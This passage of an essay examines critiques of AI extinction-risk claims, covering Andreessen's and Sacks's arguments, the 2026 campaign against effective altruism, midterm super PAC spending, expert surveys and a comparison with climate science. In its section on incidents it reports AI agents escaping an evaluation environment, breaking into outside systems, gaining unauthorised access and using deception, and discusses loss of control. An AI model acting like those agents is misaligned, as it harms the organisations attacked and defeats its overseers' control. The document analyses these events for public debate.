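A P-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted theirs upwards because they were testing many hypotheses at once. Only one change in the table has a P-value clearly below 0.05, and it is an increase. The fall of 0.42 in the second experiment has a P-value just above 0.05, but it still matters because the distraction claim predicts a fall. However, it did not reappear in the larger third experiment. In every group of that experiment, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

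*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a commentary on LessWrong, took this to mean that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes more cautiously told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. Reading five headlines is much less exposure than a year of news coverage. A person can also rate both kinds of harm nine out of ten, but a parliamentary committee with one free afternoon has to choose which to discuss. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accordingly treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals and leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites other researchers who argue that influential policy agendas have made documented harms less visible.

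Extinction may not even be a good way to hold the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, report that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public engagement. After testing messages on 1,063 people, they recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health. Kayser-Bril thinks politicians and journalists found extinction easier to relate to than statistical bias, which may also be true. To find out, someone would have to compare what legislators worked on before and after spring 2023, and what they dropped.

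Even if regulators did neglect other work because of AI risk, that wouldn't show the risk isn't real. A fire at a chemical works is still dangerous when it draws fire engines away from house fires. Evidence of distraction would be a reason to hire more regulators or divide their time differently, and deciding how to divide it would require estimating both dangers.

### What the critics want governments to do

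Most of these critics want governments to do more about AI. Bareis and colleagues want regulators to address present harms and who owns the infrastructure. Kayser-Bril criticizes von der Leyen for weakening a law. Vertesi and colleagues want tougher antitrust enforcement, higher taxes on capital gains and fewer loopholes for investors. They think the AI Act relies too much on companies to assess their own systems, and prefer the EU's Digital Markets Act, which restricts what the most powerful technology companies can do to others. Oldenburg and Papyshev want pragmatic regulation that doesn't depend on prophecies. Galanos is harder to place, but wants scholars to avoid "political quietism" by looking for people whom the usual accounts of AI leave out. Some critics, such as Milton Mueller, instead use similar arguments against regulation.

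The critics' proposals sometimes overlap with those of the people they criticise. Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Brennan points out that a government could hardly enforce it on other countries without the threat of force, which Torres had condemned Yudkowsky for accepting.

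## How opponents of AI regulation argue from origins and interests

Most academic critics of AI-risk claims want more regulation, but the investor Marc Andreessen, who wrote one of the best-known attacks on those claims, wants less. In June 2023, shortly after the Center for AI Safety published its statement about extinction, he posted an essay arguing that AI "will not destroy the world, and in fact may save it". The essay appeared on the website of a16z, the venture capital firm he runs with Ben Horowitz, which invests in AI companies.

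### Andreessen's panic, bootleggers and cult

Andreessen starts with moral panics, fears that spread until people expect a new technology to ruin society. He says electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet each caused one, and he refers readers to Pessimists Archive, a collection of old warnings about inventions. He admits that many technologies have caused harm and that a panic doesn't prove there is nothing to worry about.

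This admission matters more than he acknowledges. If every important technology causes a panic, people would have panicked about AI whether or not it was dangerous, so the panic is no evidence either way. The archive doesn't help much either, because its collectors look for warnings that now seem silly. A collection of early warnings about asbestos and leaded petrol would make pessimists look more reliable.

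Andreessen then asks who gains from regulation. Economists use the phrase "Baptists and bootleggers" for an alliance between sincere reformers and people who profit from the reform. When the United States banned alcohol in the 1920s, Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers profited by selling alcohol illegally. Andreessen thinks some people sincerely fear AI, while others want rules that would protect them from competition. He expects the bootleggers to win, as he thinks the big banks did after the 2008 financial crisis. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act partly to deal with banks that were too big to fail, and those banks are now much bigger. But the banks lobbied against much of the law, so their growth is poor evidence that they got what they wanted from it.

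Andreessen uses the word "bootlegger" very broadly. He writes that anyone who takes a salary or grants "to foster AI panic" is probably one, and he later applies this to the whole profession of AI safety experts, risk researchers and AI ethicists. Public fear may indeed help a university researcher win grants, but it also reduces what AI investors like Andreessen earn, so by his rule readers should discount his essay too.

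Andreessen sees that this isn't enough. "It isn't sufficient to simply identify the actors and impugn their motives," he writes, and he offers two direct objections to the claim that AI might kill everyone:

- The claim is a category error. AI is mathematics and code that people own and control. Evolution did not prepare it to fight for survival, so it has no goals and will no more come to life than a toaster.
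- The claim is unscientific. Nobody has put forward a testable hypothesis, or said how people would know that they were getting into danger.

These objections address the danger itself, and the demand for a test was fair. But the usual argument for the risk doesn't require AI to be alive. Deep Blue wasn't alive, yet it chose moves that beat the world chess champion. The worry is that software could choose as effectively while pursuing a goal its makers never intended. When Andreessen says that people control AI, he assumes the point in dispute.

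People can also observe whether they control AI. In September 2026, *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that the heads of several AI companies had called for slower development after AI agents hacked outside companies. Such hacking is far from extinction, but it is evidence about whether people control AI. Andreessen's prediction that AI will not destroy the world is no easier to test than the one he rejects.

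After a few paragraphs of direct argument, Andreessen says he will do what he would "normally not do" and question his opponents' motives, although he has already called many of them bootleggers. He suggests that AI researchers who express guilt are boasting about the importance of their work, as the mathematician John von Neumann said of Robert Oppenheimer and the atomic bomb. He repeats that others are paid to be afraid. Finally, he says that AI risk has become a cult. He quotes Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism, the belief that a complete transformation of society is coming, and inserts AI in square brackets throughout. This method makes a match easy to find, since Andreessen's own view that AI might lead to a "material utopia" fits the first half of the definition just as well.

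The essay closely resembles the two-step debunking that Latour described in 2004. Andreessen first treats the danger as a projection, an old myth familiar from Prometheus, *Frankenstein* and the *Terminator* films that people have attached to a machine with no aims. He then attributes belief in the danger to vanity, salaries and a cult. He is also a realist about what he loves, as Latour said critics are. He calls AI quite possibly the best thing civilisation has ever created and expects it to become "the control layer for everything in the world". This isn't quite a contradiction, because a tool can be powerful without having aims of its own. Still, readers who share his expectation might want a longer discussion of whether anyone will control AI.

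### Sacks and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI, went further than Andreessen and used donors to explain public opinion. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, describes a post on X in which Sacks said that people's distrust of AI was not organic. He blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires. His argument has roughly four steps:

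1. A few donors have put more than $1 billion into groups concerned with existential risk from AI.
2. The groups used this "propaganda money" for a worldwide publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI.
3. Only 39% of Americans think AI's benefits outweigh its harms, compared with 83% of people in China.
4. The campaign explains the difference.

For the first step, Sacks cited Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher of technology culture who has spent years mapping the groups that promote strict AI regulation or a moratorium. She lists hundreds of them and traces much of their money to a small circle of donors that includes Dustin Moskovitz (a co-founder of Facebook), Jaan Tallinn (of Skype), Vitalik Buterin (who created the cryptocurrency Ethereum) and Sam Bankman-Fried (who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and later went to prison for fraud). Moskovitz's organisation, Open Philanthropy, was "by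 far" the largest donor. Weiss-Blatt concludes that the movement is top-down rather than grassroots.

The first step is the strongest, because anyone can check who gave money to whom. The second is weaker, because the billion dollars can't all be counted as spending on publicity. It also went to studying and reducing the risk, and Roytburg notes that Open Philanthropy funds technical research at AI companies.

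The comparison with China proves very little because the two countries also differ in their politics, newspapers and recent economic growth, any of which could affect what people think of a new technology. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 gives the same two percentages, along with 40% for Canada and 36% for the Netherlands. To blame American distrust on donors, Sacks would need to show that it rose where and when the donors' campaigns reached people, or explain why the Dutch distrust AI more.

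Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes a popular newsletter on effective altruism, replied to Roytburg that most people worried about cheating, bias and jobs, which are not the dangers that the billionaires talk about. If he was right, the public's fears were not the ones the donors had funded. He also said that the fact that some wealthy people think a risk is serious "isn't an argument against it". That is correct, and by the same reasoning, the fact that other wealthy people think the risk is nonsense isn't evidence that it is real.

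### The campaign against effective altruism

The argument became a government campaign in September 2026. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Elon Musk, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had all called for slower development. On 14 September, President Trump told Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, "The robots will not be taking over," and "The whole thing is a hoax." Scribner (2026) reports in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that on social media Trump also compared fears of AI to "Russiagate" and his own impeachments.

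Gold (2026) reported in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". Sacks, who had left his White House post but still advised Trump, repeated his claim about the Doomer Industrial Complex.

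Curi and Caputo obtained a memo that circulated in the White House the following week. In it, a political adviser to Trump who worked outside the White House wrote that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". (Some effective altruists worry about the suffering of shrimp.) The adviser named Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, among the people who had built the network. Some of the hostility was personal. White House officials had earlier advised against a meeting between Amodei and Trump because, as one put it, "Dario's a little too weird".

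The ties to effective altruism are partly real. Scribner reports that Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and that *Time* found deep connections to the movement among Anthropic's early staff and funders. Neither Dario nor Daniela Amodei has identified as an effective altruist, and Anthropic has tried to distance itself from the movement. But the OpenAI grant is evidence against the memo's claim of a plot against American AI, because donors involved in such a plot would have been unlikely to help start the country's most famous AI company.

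The slogan and the published parts of the memo contain nothing about what AI systems can do. Readers are meant to infer that people with strange views about shrimp are probably wrong about AI too. That inference has a little merit if the reader knows nothing else about the people giving the warning. But whether engineers can keep control of an AI system is mostly a factual question, unlike the moral question of how much shrimp matter.

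Values do affect how much people should sacrifice to avoid a small risk, and the memo's author complains that effective altruists favour "future hypothetical people over the living". Many of them do give great weight to future generations, but the argument for taking extinction seriously doesn't depend on that. If there were a 1% chance that AI would kill everyone, the expected number of deaths among the eight billion people alive today would be 80 million. A voter who cares only about Americans would count about 3.4 million expected deaths, and might still want a safety law. Anyone who wants to dismiss the risk has to argue that 1% is far too high, as Andreessen at least tried to do.

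Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, describes the campaign against effective altruists as an attempt to discredit anxiety about AI before it led to legislation. The Trump administration feared losing ground to China, and that a slowdown would bring down a stock market that had risen on AI shares. Effective altruists were a convenient target. In a 2024 survey of the movement, 70% leaned left, and most were white men with an average age of about 32.

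By then the fear had spread well beyond them. In a *Politico* poll that Forlini cites, 63% of Americans said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Forlini suggests that hostility to AI grew after the campaign began, but the poll can't show that the campaign backfired. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), which reports a similar result, appeared on 16 September, only two days after Trump's "hoax" remark. On 30 September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of respondents were concerned about a potential threat to human survival and 86% wanted independent safety standards for AI companies.

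These polls weaken Adelstein's reply to Sacks, because many people now share the fear that the billionaires talk about. Sacks could say that the propaganda had finally worked. A simpler explanation is that the heads of the leading AI companies had just told everyone to slow down. The polls make it hard to present the fear as the private obsession of a sect, but they don't show that the danger is real, since most respondents know little about AI and "moderate risk" could mean 1% to one person and 30% to another.

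The philosopher Peter Singer, who helped to launch the movement, replied in his October newsletter with *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (Jamil, 2026). He pointed out that donors had directed $1.4 billion to charities that should save more than 340,000 lives, and he mentioned how unpopular Trump was. His reply answers the insult about shrimp and families, but neither malaria nets nor shrimp have much to do with the dangers of AI.

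### Who spent what in the 2026 midterms

Both sides of the AI regulation debate had rich backers in the congressional elections of November 2026. The backers worked mainly through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) puts spending by AI-focused super PACs at $72.3 million as of 6 November.

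| Side | Main committees and their backers | Spent | Competitive races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against tougher rules | Leading the Future: Andreessen and Horowitz ($25 million each), OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman ($25 million) | $27.9 million | Leading the Future lost the three general-election contests it chose |
| For tougher rules | Public First: Amodei and Anthropic researchers. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together: AI workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | $44.4 million | Public First's Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost. Every candidate the other two groups targeted lost |

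The side that wanted tougher rules therefore spent about 60% more. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, gives a consistent total of $250 million for the two industries, of which $170 million came from cryptocurrency and the remaining $80 million from AI. Larger figures usually don't measure spending on candidates. According to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), AI companies and investors had given over $180 million to political groups by late September, but groups don't spend everything they receive on candidates. Gage reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit linked to Public First. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, notes that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's donations on elections.

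Leading the Future's backers want one federal law that overrides the states' AI laws. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) summarises the industry's argument that fifty sets of rules would slow development and help China. The two largest networks did most of their spending early. Sledge counts $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state AI safety law.

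Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Gage is more careful, since Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats that year and most of the losing targets were Republicans, which makes it hard to say what effect the money had.

The election also suggests a better explanation for why people distrust AI. Voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats in key races. In a Gallup poll cited by the Campaign Legal Center, 70% of Americans opposed a data centre in their own area, mainly because of the environment and their quality of life. People can hold these objections without having read a billionaire's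 warnings about godlike machines, so Sacks's theory explains this part of the distrust very poorly.

### Did any of this come from scholars?

Hansson's study of climate denial suggests looking for three kinds of evidence: arguments that resemble those of scholars, scholars who take the same side, and acknowledged borrowing. The resemblances are easy to find in the dispute over AI.

| Argument | Opponents of regulation | Academic and other critics |
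|---|---|---|
| The fear belongs to an ideology | Andreessen's apocalypse cult, Michael's "deep-rooted ideology" | Gebru and Torres on TESCREAL |
| The alarm comes from the wrong people | Andreessen on paid experts | Galanos on celebrities with little experience of AI |
| Established companies want rules that suit them | Andreessen on bootleggers | Vertesi and colleagues on Altman's call for licences |
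| Talk of doom crowds out real problems | Andreessen on hysteria that hides serious concerns | Kayser-Bril on the industry's strategy |

People can use these arguments for opposite purposes. Gebru and Torres want companies to stop trying to build AGI, while Andreessen wants them to hurry. He is unlikely to have learned the arguments from them, since critics of TESCREAL count people like him among its believers. He also regards many of the academic critics as part of the panic. He lists the "AI ethicist" among the professionals who are paid to be doomers, and treats worries about algorithmic bias as a pretext for censorship.

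Liberals and the left use the same kind of argument. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, published in *The New Republic*, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) writes that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted. The adviser who wrote the White House memo saw effective altruists as globalists who looked down on ordinary Americans. A Democratic donor with money in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that the movement's claims about AI safety were "bullshit". Each of them started with who effective altruists are and reached a conclusion that matched their existing politics.

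The clearest example of a scholar who opposes AI regulation is Milton Mueller, who teaches public policy at the Georgia Institute of Technology and has long studied internet governance. In December 2025, the *Journal of Cyber Policy* published his article *Artificial General Intelligence*, whose subtitle calls AGI "the illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance". The Internet Governance Project's *The Myth of AGI*, which announced an earlier version, says that Mueller found three related fallacies behind the scenarios in which AGI destroys humanity. It also calls his paper the first systematic evaluation of the assumptions and logic behind these fears. This somewhat overstates the paper's novelty, since philosophers such as Thorstad had already examined some of them.

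Mueller (2025), in *Rethinking AI Governance*, gives separate reasons for opposing many current proposals. He argues that every problem people attribute to AI arose earlier with the internet and other computing, so nobody can clearly separate AI from the rest of computing and regulate it alone. In his view, many proposals are unworkable, or would centralise power to an extraordinary degree and might backfire on the people who made them.

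Mueller sounds like a debunker when he uses the word "illusion," and he makes a version of the distraction claim, but he seems to rely mainly on the content of the doomsday scenarios and the practical difficulty of the proposed rules, and much less on who believes in the scenarios. Buttel, by contrast, explained belief in global warming by the believers' interests. If Mueller has misjudged AGI, an opponent can find the faulty premise. The idea that AGI is a myth also doesn't lead naturally to his politics. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* uses it against the companies, which have made AGI's supposed power central to their pitch to investors.

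Investors and officials rarely acknowledge borrowing from researchers who criticise the AI-risk movement, and Sacks's use of Weiss-Blatt is the only clear case here. Andreessen names Pessimists Archive, some economists, Wikipedia and a few historical figures as his sources. The passages Curi and Caputo quote from the White House memo don't refer to any scholar, and neither do the slogans or television interviews.

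Sacks's citation is still more direct than anything Hansson found for climate denial, where no denier named a constructivist as a source. But Sacks took a list of donors and a funding figure from Weiss-Blatt, not a theory of knowledge. Tracing who pays whom is the sort of patient work Latour wanted critics to do. Sacks then treated the network as a hidden power that explained what a whole country thought, without tracing the remaining links between the donors and the public.

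Andreessen and the Defense Department would probably have made much the same arguments if scholars had never written about AI risk, though Sacks might have needed someone else to add up the grants. The phrase "Baptists and bootleggers" comes from free-market economics, where Bruce Yandle introduced it in 1983. Politicians have long accused their opponents of foreign or elitist loyalties. Bankman-Fried's conviction gave the public a reason to distrust effective altruism. Andreessen's essay also came out before most of the academic criticism, including the paper on TESCREAL, although Gebru and Torres were already using the acronym in public.

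### What is sound in the complaints

Weiss-Blatt's research gives readers a reason to adjust their beliefs, because fifty groups that depend on one foundation don't offer fifty independent opinions. Donors can also distort a field without corrupting anybody. Suppose 100 researchers study the danger from AI, and half of them think it is serious. A donor who shares their worry funds 40 of those 50 and five of the others. If nobody else can afford to publish, readers will see eight papers by worried researchers for every one by an unworried researcher, even though the field is evenly divided and every researcher is honest.

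Readers can correct for the donor's influence by looking for people who don't depend on the donor's money and by checking the papers' arguments and experiments directly. Geoffrey Hinton was already famous and did not need a grant from Moskovitz. Executives such as Altman and Amodei don't depend on such grants either, but they have interests of their own, so their warnings need checking too. The same reasoning applies to researchers whom AI companies pay, and to the think tanks and political groups that investors support.

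The worry about regulatory capture, in which an industry gets its regulator to serve the industry's interests, is also reasonable. A company with a thousand lawyers can afford a licence that would ruin a start-up, and a slowdown that kept every company in its current position would suit whoever was ahead. Anthropic supports tougher rules and has given millions of dollars to a group that promotes them. The company may well be sincere, but legislators should still check whether the rules it prefers would hurt its smaller competitors.

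But companies can capture a government by preventing rules as well as by writing them. The Campaign Legal Center compares the AI industry's political spending with that of oil and drug companies, which have paid for decades to get the policies they want. Andreessen and Horowitz together gave $50 million to Leading the Future, which is trying to replace state laws with a single federal one. Anyone who distrusts Anthropic's proposals because of capture has the same reason to distrust theirs.

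Evidence of capture also doesn't show whether the danger is real. Andreessen concedes that bootleggers exploit reformers "even when the Baptists are right". Drug companies may benefit from expensive safety trials that keep out small rivals, but untested drugs can still kill people. Someone worried about capture should therefore check who would bear the costs of the particular law. California's SB 1047, for example, applied mainly to models that cost more than $100 million to train, so most start-ups would have escaped its main requirements, and the big companies that might have been its bootleggers opposed it.

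## Where the comparison between climate science and AI risk holds and where it fails

Latour had good reason to be alarmed in 2003, because researchers had already shown that the planet was warming. Scholars who study how people came to fear AI can't yet know whether their work helps others dismiss a comparable truth. How much they should worry depends partly on how closely the two cases match.

### How far the experts agree

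By 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had called the human influence on warming "unequivocal". AI researchers have not reached similar agreement about whether AI could cause human extinction, and the views they seem to hold depend a good deal on the question they are asked.

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* gives a very different impression. A University College London team had asked researchers in more than 90 countries what worried them most about AI, and Karanam sorted 3,718 answers by hand.

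The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* presents the forecasts that a panel of AI experts made in May and June 2026. Sandle (2026) reported the most recent survey on 7 November in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*.

| Survey | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | How likely is extinction or something similarly bad? | Median 5%, or 10% on one wording |
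| Karanam, before the incidents of 2026 | What worries you most about AI? | Malicious use 10.6%, misinformation 8.8%, alignment and control 4.0%, existential risk 3.4% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, mid-2026 | How likely is AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than 10% of people? | Median 10% if AI progresses rapidly until 2030, 2% if it progresses slowly |
| Sandle, November 2026 | Should developers slow or stop work on the most advanced AI? | More than half in favour |

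The first two results are compatible. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. Asked the same question, some climate scientists might name drought or their own funding, and nobody would conclude that they doubted global warming. Karanam's answer to the question in the title, "Our survey suggests not", therefore goes further than the survey allows.

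Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported complaints that the 2023 survey was biased towards alarm. It also noted that AI Impacts, which ran the survey, was partly funded by Open Philanthropy and other supporters of effective altruism. The objection to its funding is fair up to a point, since whoever writes the questions can influence the answers. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that four differently worded questions about apocalyptic outcomes produced similar medians. But the same organisation wrote all four, so a survey by people with different funders would be more convincing.

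The November result concerns policy. Researchers might want a slowdown because of cyberattacks or lost jobs while thinking extinction very unlikely.

Estimates by individual researchers differ even more. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% but gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave a figure of at least 10% and called that "ridiculously high".

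It makes no sense to average these figures, because they cover different periods and conditions. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains that researchers inside a lab may say 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while other people hear it as they would the odds of a plane crash. The IPCC's "likely" was also a judgement, but about the cause of a warming that scientists had already measured.

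Other scholars remain unpersuaded. Bareis and colleagues (2026) consider such futures closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible ones. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) regard a model's "loss of control" as an abstract risk that distracts from companies' legal liability.

There is more agreement on the narrower claim that people lack reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems. In 2023 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the world needed a body for AI like the IPCC, and the UN General Assembly later set one up with 40 members. That body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), made the claim in its first report, in July 2026. It also wrote that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents, systems that plan and act with little supervision, will follow instructions.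 The report represents a broad consensus of the members, though none had to endorse every point.

Constructivist critique is less dangerous here than it was for climate science, because experts disagree about the risk of extinction from AI. Scholars who show that extinction forecasts have a social history are not undermining an established finding. They could do more harm if readers took that history as a reason to think that engineers already know how to control AI agents.

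### Forecasts and incidents

Climate scientists can check their claims against decades of measured warming. Projections published since the 1970s have mostly come close to the warming that followed. Discrediting the scientists would not change the measured temperatures.

The case for AI risk has relied much more than climate science on reasoning about systems that didn't exist yet. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an academic AI researcher recalls a 2017 meeting at Asilomar, where university researchers disliked such speculation and, after the "AI winters", preferred rigorous results. By late 2026, the researcher thought AI could already do so much that little speculation was needed. This argument is persuasive about what AI can do, but a system's ability to cause great harm doesn't show that it will.

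In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. They found that optimists and pessimists about existential risk disagreed about forecasts and about what causes what, but rarely about current facts.

Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy agree on the present state of the technology, and both consider extinction unacceptable. LeCun expects gradual development to leave time for countermeasures, such as personal AI assistants that block manipulative messages like a spam filter. Yampolskiy replies that permanent safety would require the most complex software ever written to run without a bug for a century or more, and that people would get no second chance.

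One podcast's guests are not a representative sample of experts, and human coders checked only thirty speakers. But if the pattern holds among experts generally, a history of who funded whom won't settle the dispute, because it contains no evidence about whether countermeasures would work.

In the summer of 2026, people gained direct evidence of AI systems misbehaving outside the laboratory. AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that hundreds of agents had taken part, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) note in *Who Can Say No?* that no human directed the individual steps. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own evaluations and found three incidents, later four,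 in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

The UK government's AI Security Institute had a similar experience in July, when a model it was testing attacked a real software project and used deception. The institute later replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. The attacks did not become rarer, although the model often said attacking would be harmful when asked separately.

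*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, lists three conditions for losing control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. The panel found all three in the OpenAI incident. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat uncertainty about one as evidence that AI would stay controllable.

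Tucker and colleagues think the panel mistook corporate misbehaviour for a technical mystery. They have a point, since the panel itself says the immediate lesson is that basic cybersecurity was neglected. OpenAI's engineers had noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until July. The British institute had run its own test with internet access and with cyber safeguards turned off.

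But negligence better explains how the agents got out than why they behaved as they did once they could. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI wiped the message board the agents had been using to communicate, and the agents built a new one within days of the evaluations restarting. An unlocked door helps explain a burglary, but most people who find a door unlocked don't go in. A company can be careless and also have trained a system that does things nobody wanted.

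The incidents also bear on a sceptical argument that Swoboda and colleagues call "Checkpoints for Intervention", whose proponents expect people to have opportunities to step in before a disaster. In this case people did step in, and the damage was very far from extinction, but they also missed a warning for about two months. Both sceptics and pessimists can therefore find support in the incidents, and choosing between them requires forecasting how well people will do against more capable agents.

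Debunking can do more damage to work on AI risk than it could to climate science, because so much of the case for AI risk still depends on forecasts. Climate science has a century of temperature records that readers can consult if they stop trusting the forecasters. For AI risk they have only a few incidents, and the companies hold most of the records of those. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* notes that METR's review of the OpenAI incident was to be brief and limited to particular questions, not a full investigation of its causes.

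For the same reason, patient constructivist work is more useful here. Latour and Woolgar followed how a difference between two curves became a fact about TRF. Someone could similarly follow how a record of an agent's actions becomes a published finding about "misalignment", and ask who may read the record and who decides which incidents are minor. The answers might strengthen or weaken the finding.

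In one respect, AI risk now resembles climate science in 1990 more than in 2003. In 1990 the IPCC still could not say whether the observed warming was largely natural. But scientists had by then known for over a century that carbon dioxide traps heat, while AI researchers have no equally well-tested theory for predicting what a more capable agent will do. Evidence for the warming grew stronger after 1990, but that does not mean evidence for extinction from AI will too.

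### An industry on both sides

Fossil-fuel companies generally resisted the finding that their products were warming the planet, with exceptions such as BP, whose chief executive accepted in 1997 that companies should take the risk seriously. But a sociologist who cast doubt on the warming in the 1990s could easily have seen that the fossil-fuel industry would welcome it.

AI companies both warn of the danger and build the technology. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of the leading companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that the industry must improve its most advanced systems more slowly, and promised outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and made the same promise. The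 Trump administration's position, quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), was "We can't pause", because China wouldn't.

Meanwhile the companies kept building. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic made agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. They argue that each company can slow only itself, so all of them may move faster than any thinks wise. That would explain their behaviour without hypocrisy, but hypocritical companies could give the same explanation.

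People usually give extra weight to a statement that harms the speaker, such as a company's warning that its own product is dangerous. The warning is less convincing if the company is also asking for licensing rules that could benefit it. Vertesi and colleagues suspect Altman of roughly this motive, and Andreessen suspects the big AI companies of it. Actions that cost money are better evidence of sincerity than statements. According to Axios, OpenAI paused parts of its development of advanced models after the break-in. The pause makes it less likely that the warnings are only marketing, but it doesn't show that they are correct.

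People who campaign about AI risk have also turned against a company that warns of it. On 18 November 2026, more than three years after its *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, the Center for AI Safety released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also pointed out that in February the company had dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

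The signatories included safety researchers, people who want AI development to speed up, and the psychologist Steven Pinker, who has long doubted that AI will destroy humanity, so they can't all have had the same reasons. But the statement is hard to reconcile with the view that talk of extinction is the industry's advertising, because an organisation that had done much to spread the warning was attacking a company that repeated it, just as the company prepared to sell shares to the public. It is equally hard to reconcile with the White House memo that placed the Amodeis inside a single "AI-doom pipeline".

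This split makes it harder for critics to predict whom they will help. AI money went to both sides in the midterm elections, so a scholar may please Andreessen by attacking the warnings or Anthropic by defending them. A critic of AI-risk claims is therefore less likely than Buttel was to serve the interests of a whole industry. But pointing out interests is also less informative, because a reader who discounts every claim that benefits an AI company must discount both the warnings and the reassurances.

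### What a mistake would cost

Critics can err by weakening a true warning or by failing to challenge a false one.

Weakening the true warning about the climate helped delay cuts in emissions. Much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so the delay did lasting harm, but later governments could still limit further warming. If the worst warnings about AI are true, there may be no later government to correct the mistake. Leaving a false warning unchallenged would do harm too. Governments might delay useful medicines, protect large companies from smaller rivals, or take the central control over computing that Mueller fears. People might also ignore the next warning.

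The Forecasting Research Institute's medians show how much depends on the forecast. A catastrophe that killed 10% of eight billion people would kill 800 million. A 10% chance of that means 80 million expected deaths, and a 2% chance means 16 million. Suppose a law would remove one hundredth of the risk but delay by a year a treatment that saves 300,000 lives annually. The law would prevent 800,000 expected deaths if the chance is 10% and 160,000 if it is 2%, so it would save lives on balance only in the first case.

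| Forecast | Expected deaths from AI | Lives the law saves | Lives the delay costs | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid progress, 10% | 80 million | 800,000 | 300,000 | 500,000 saved |
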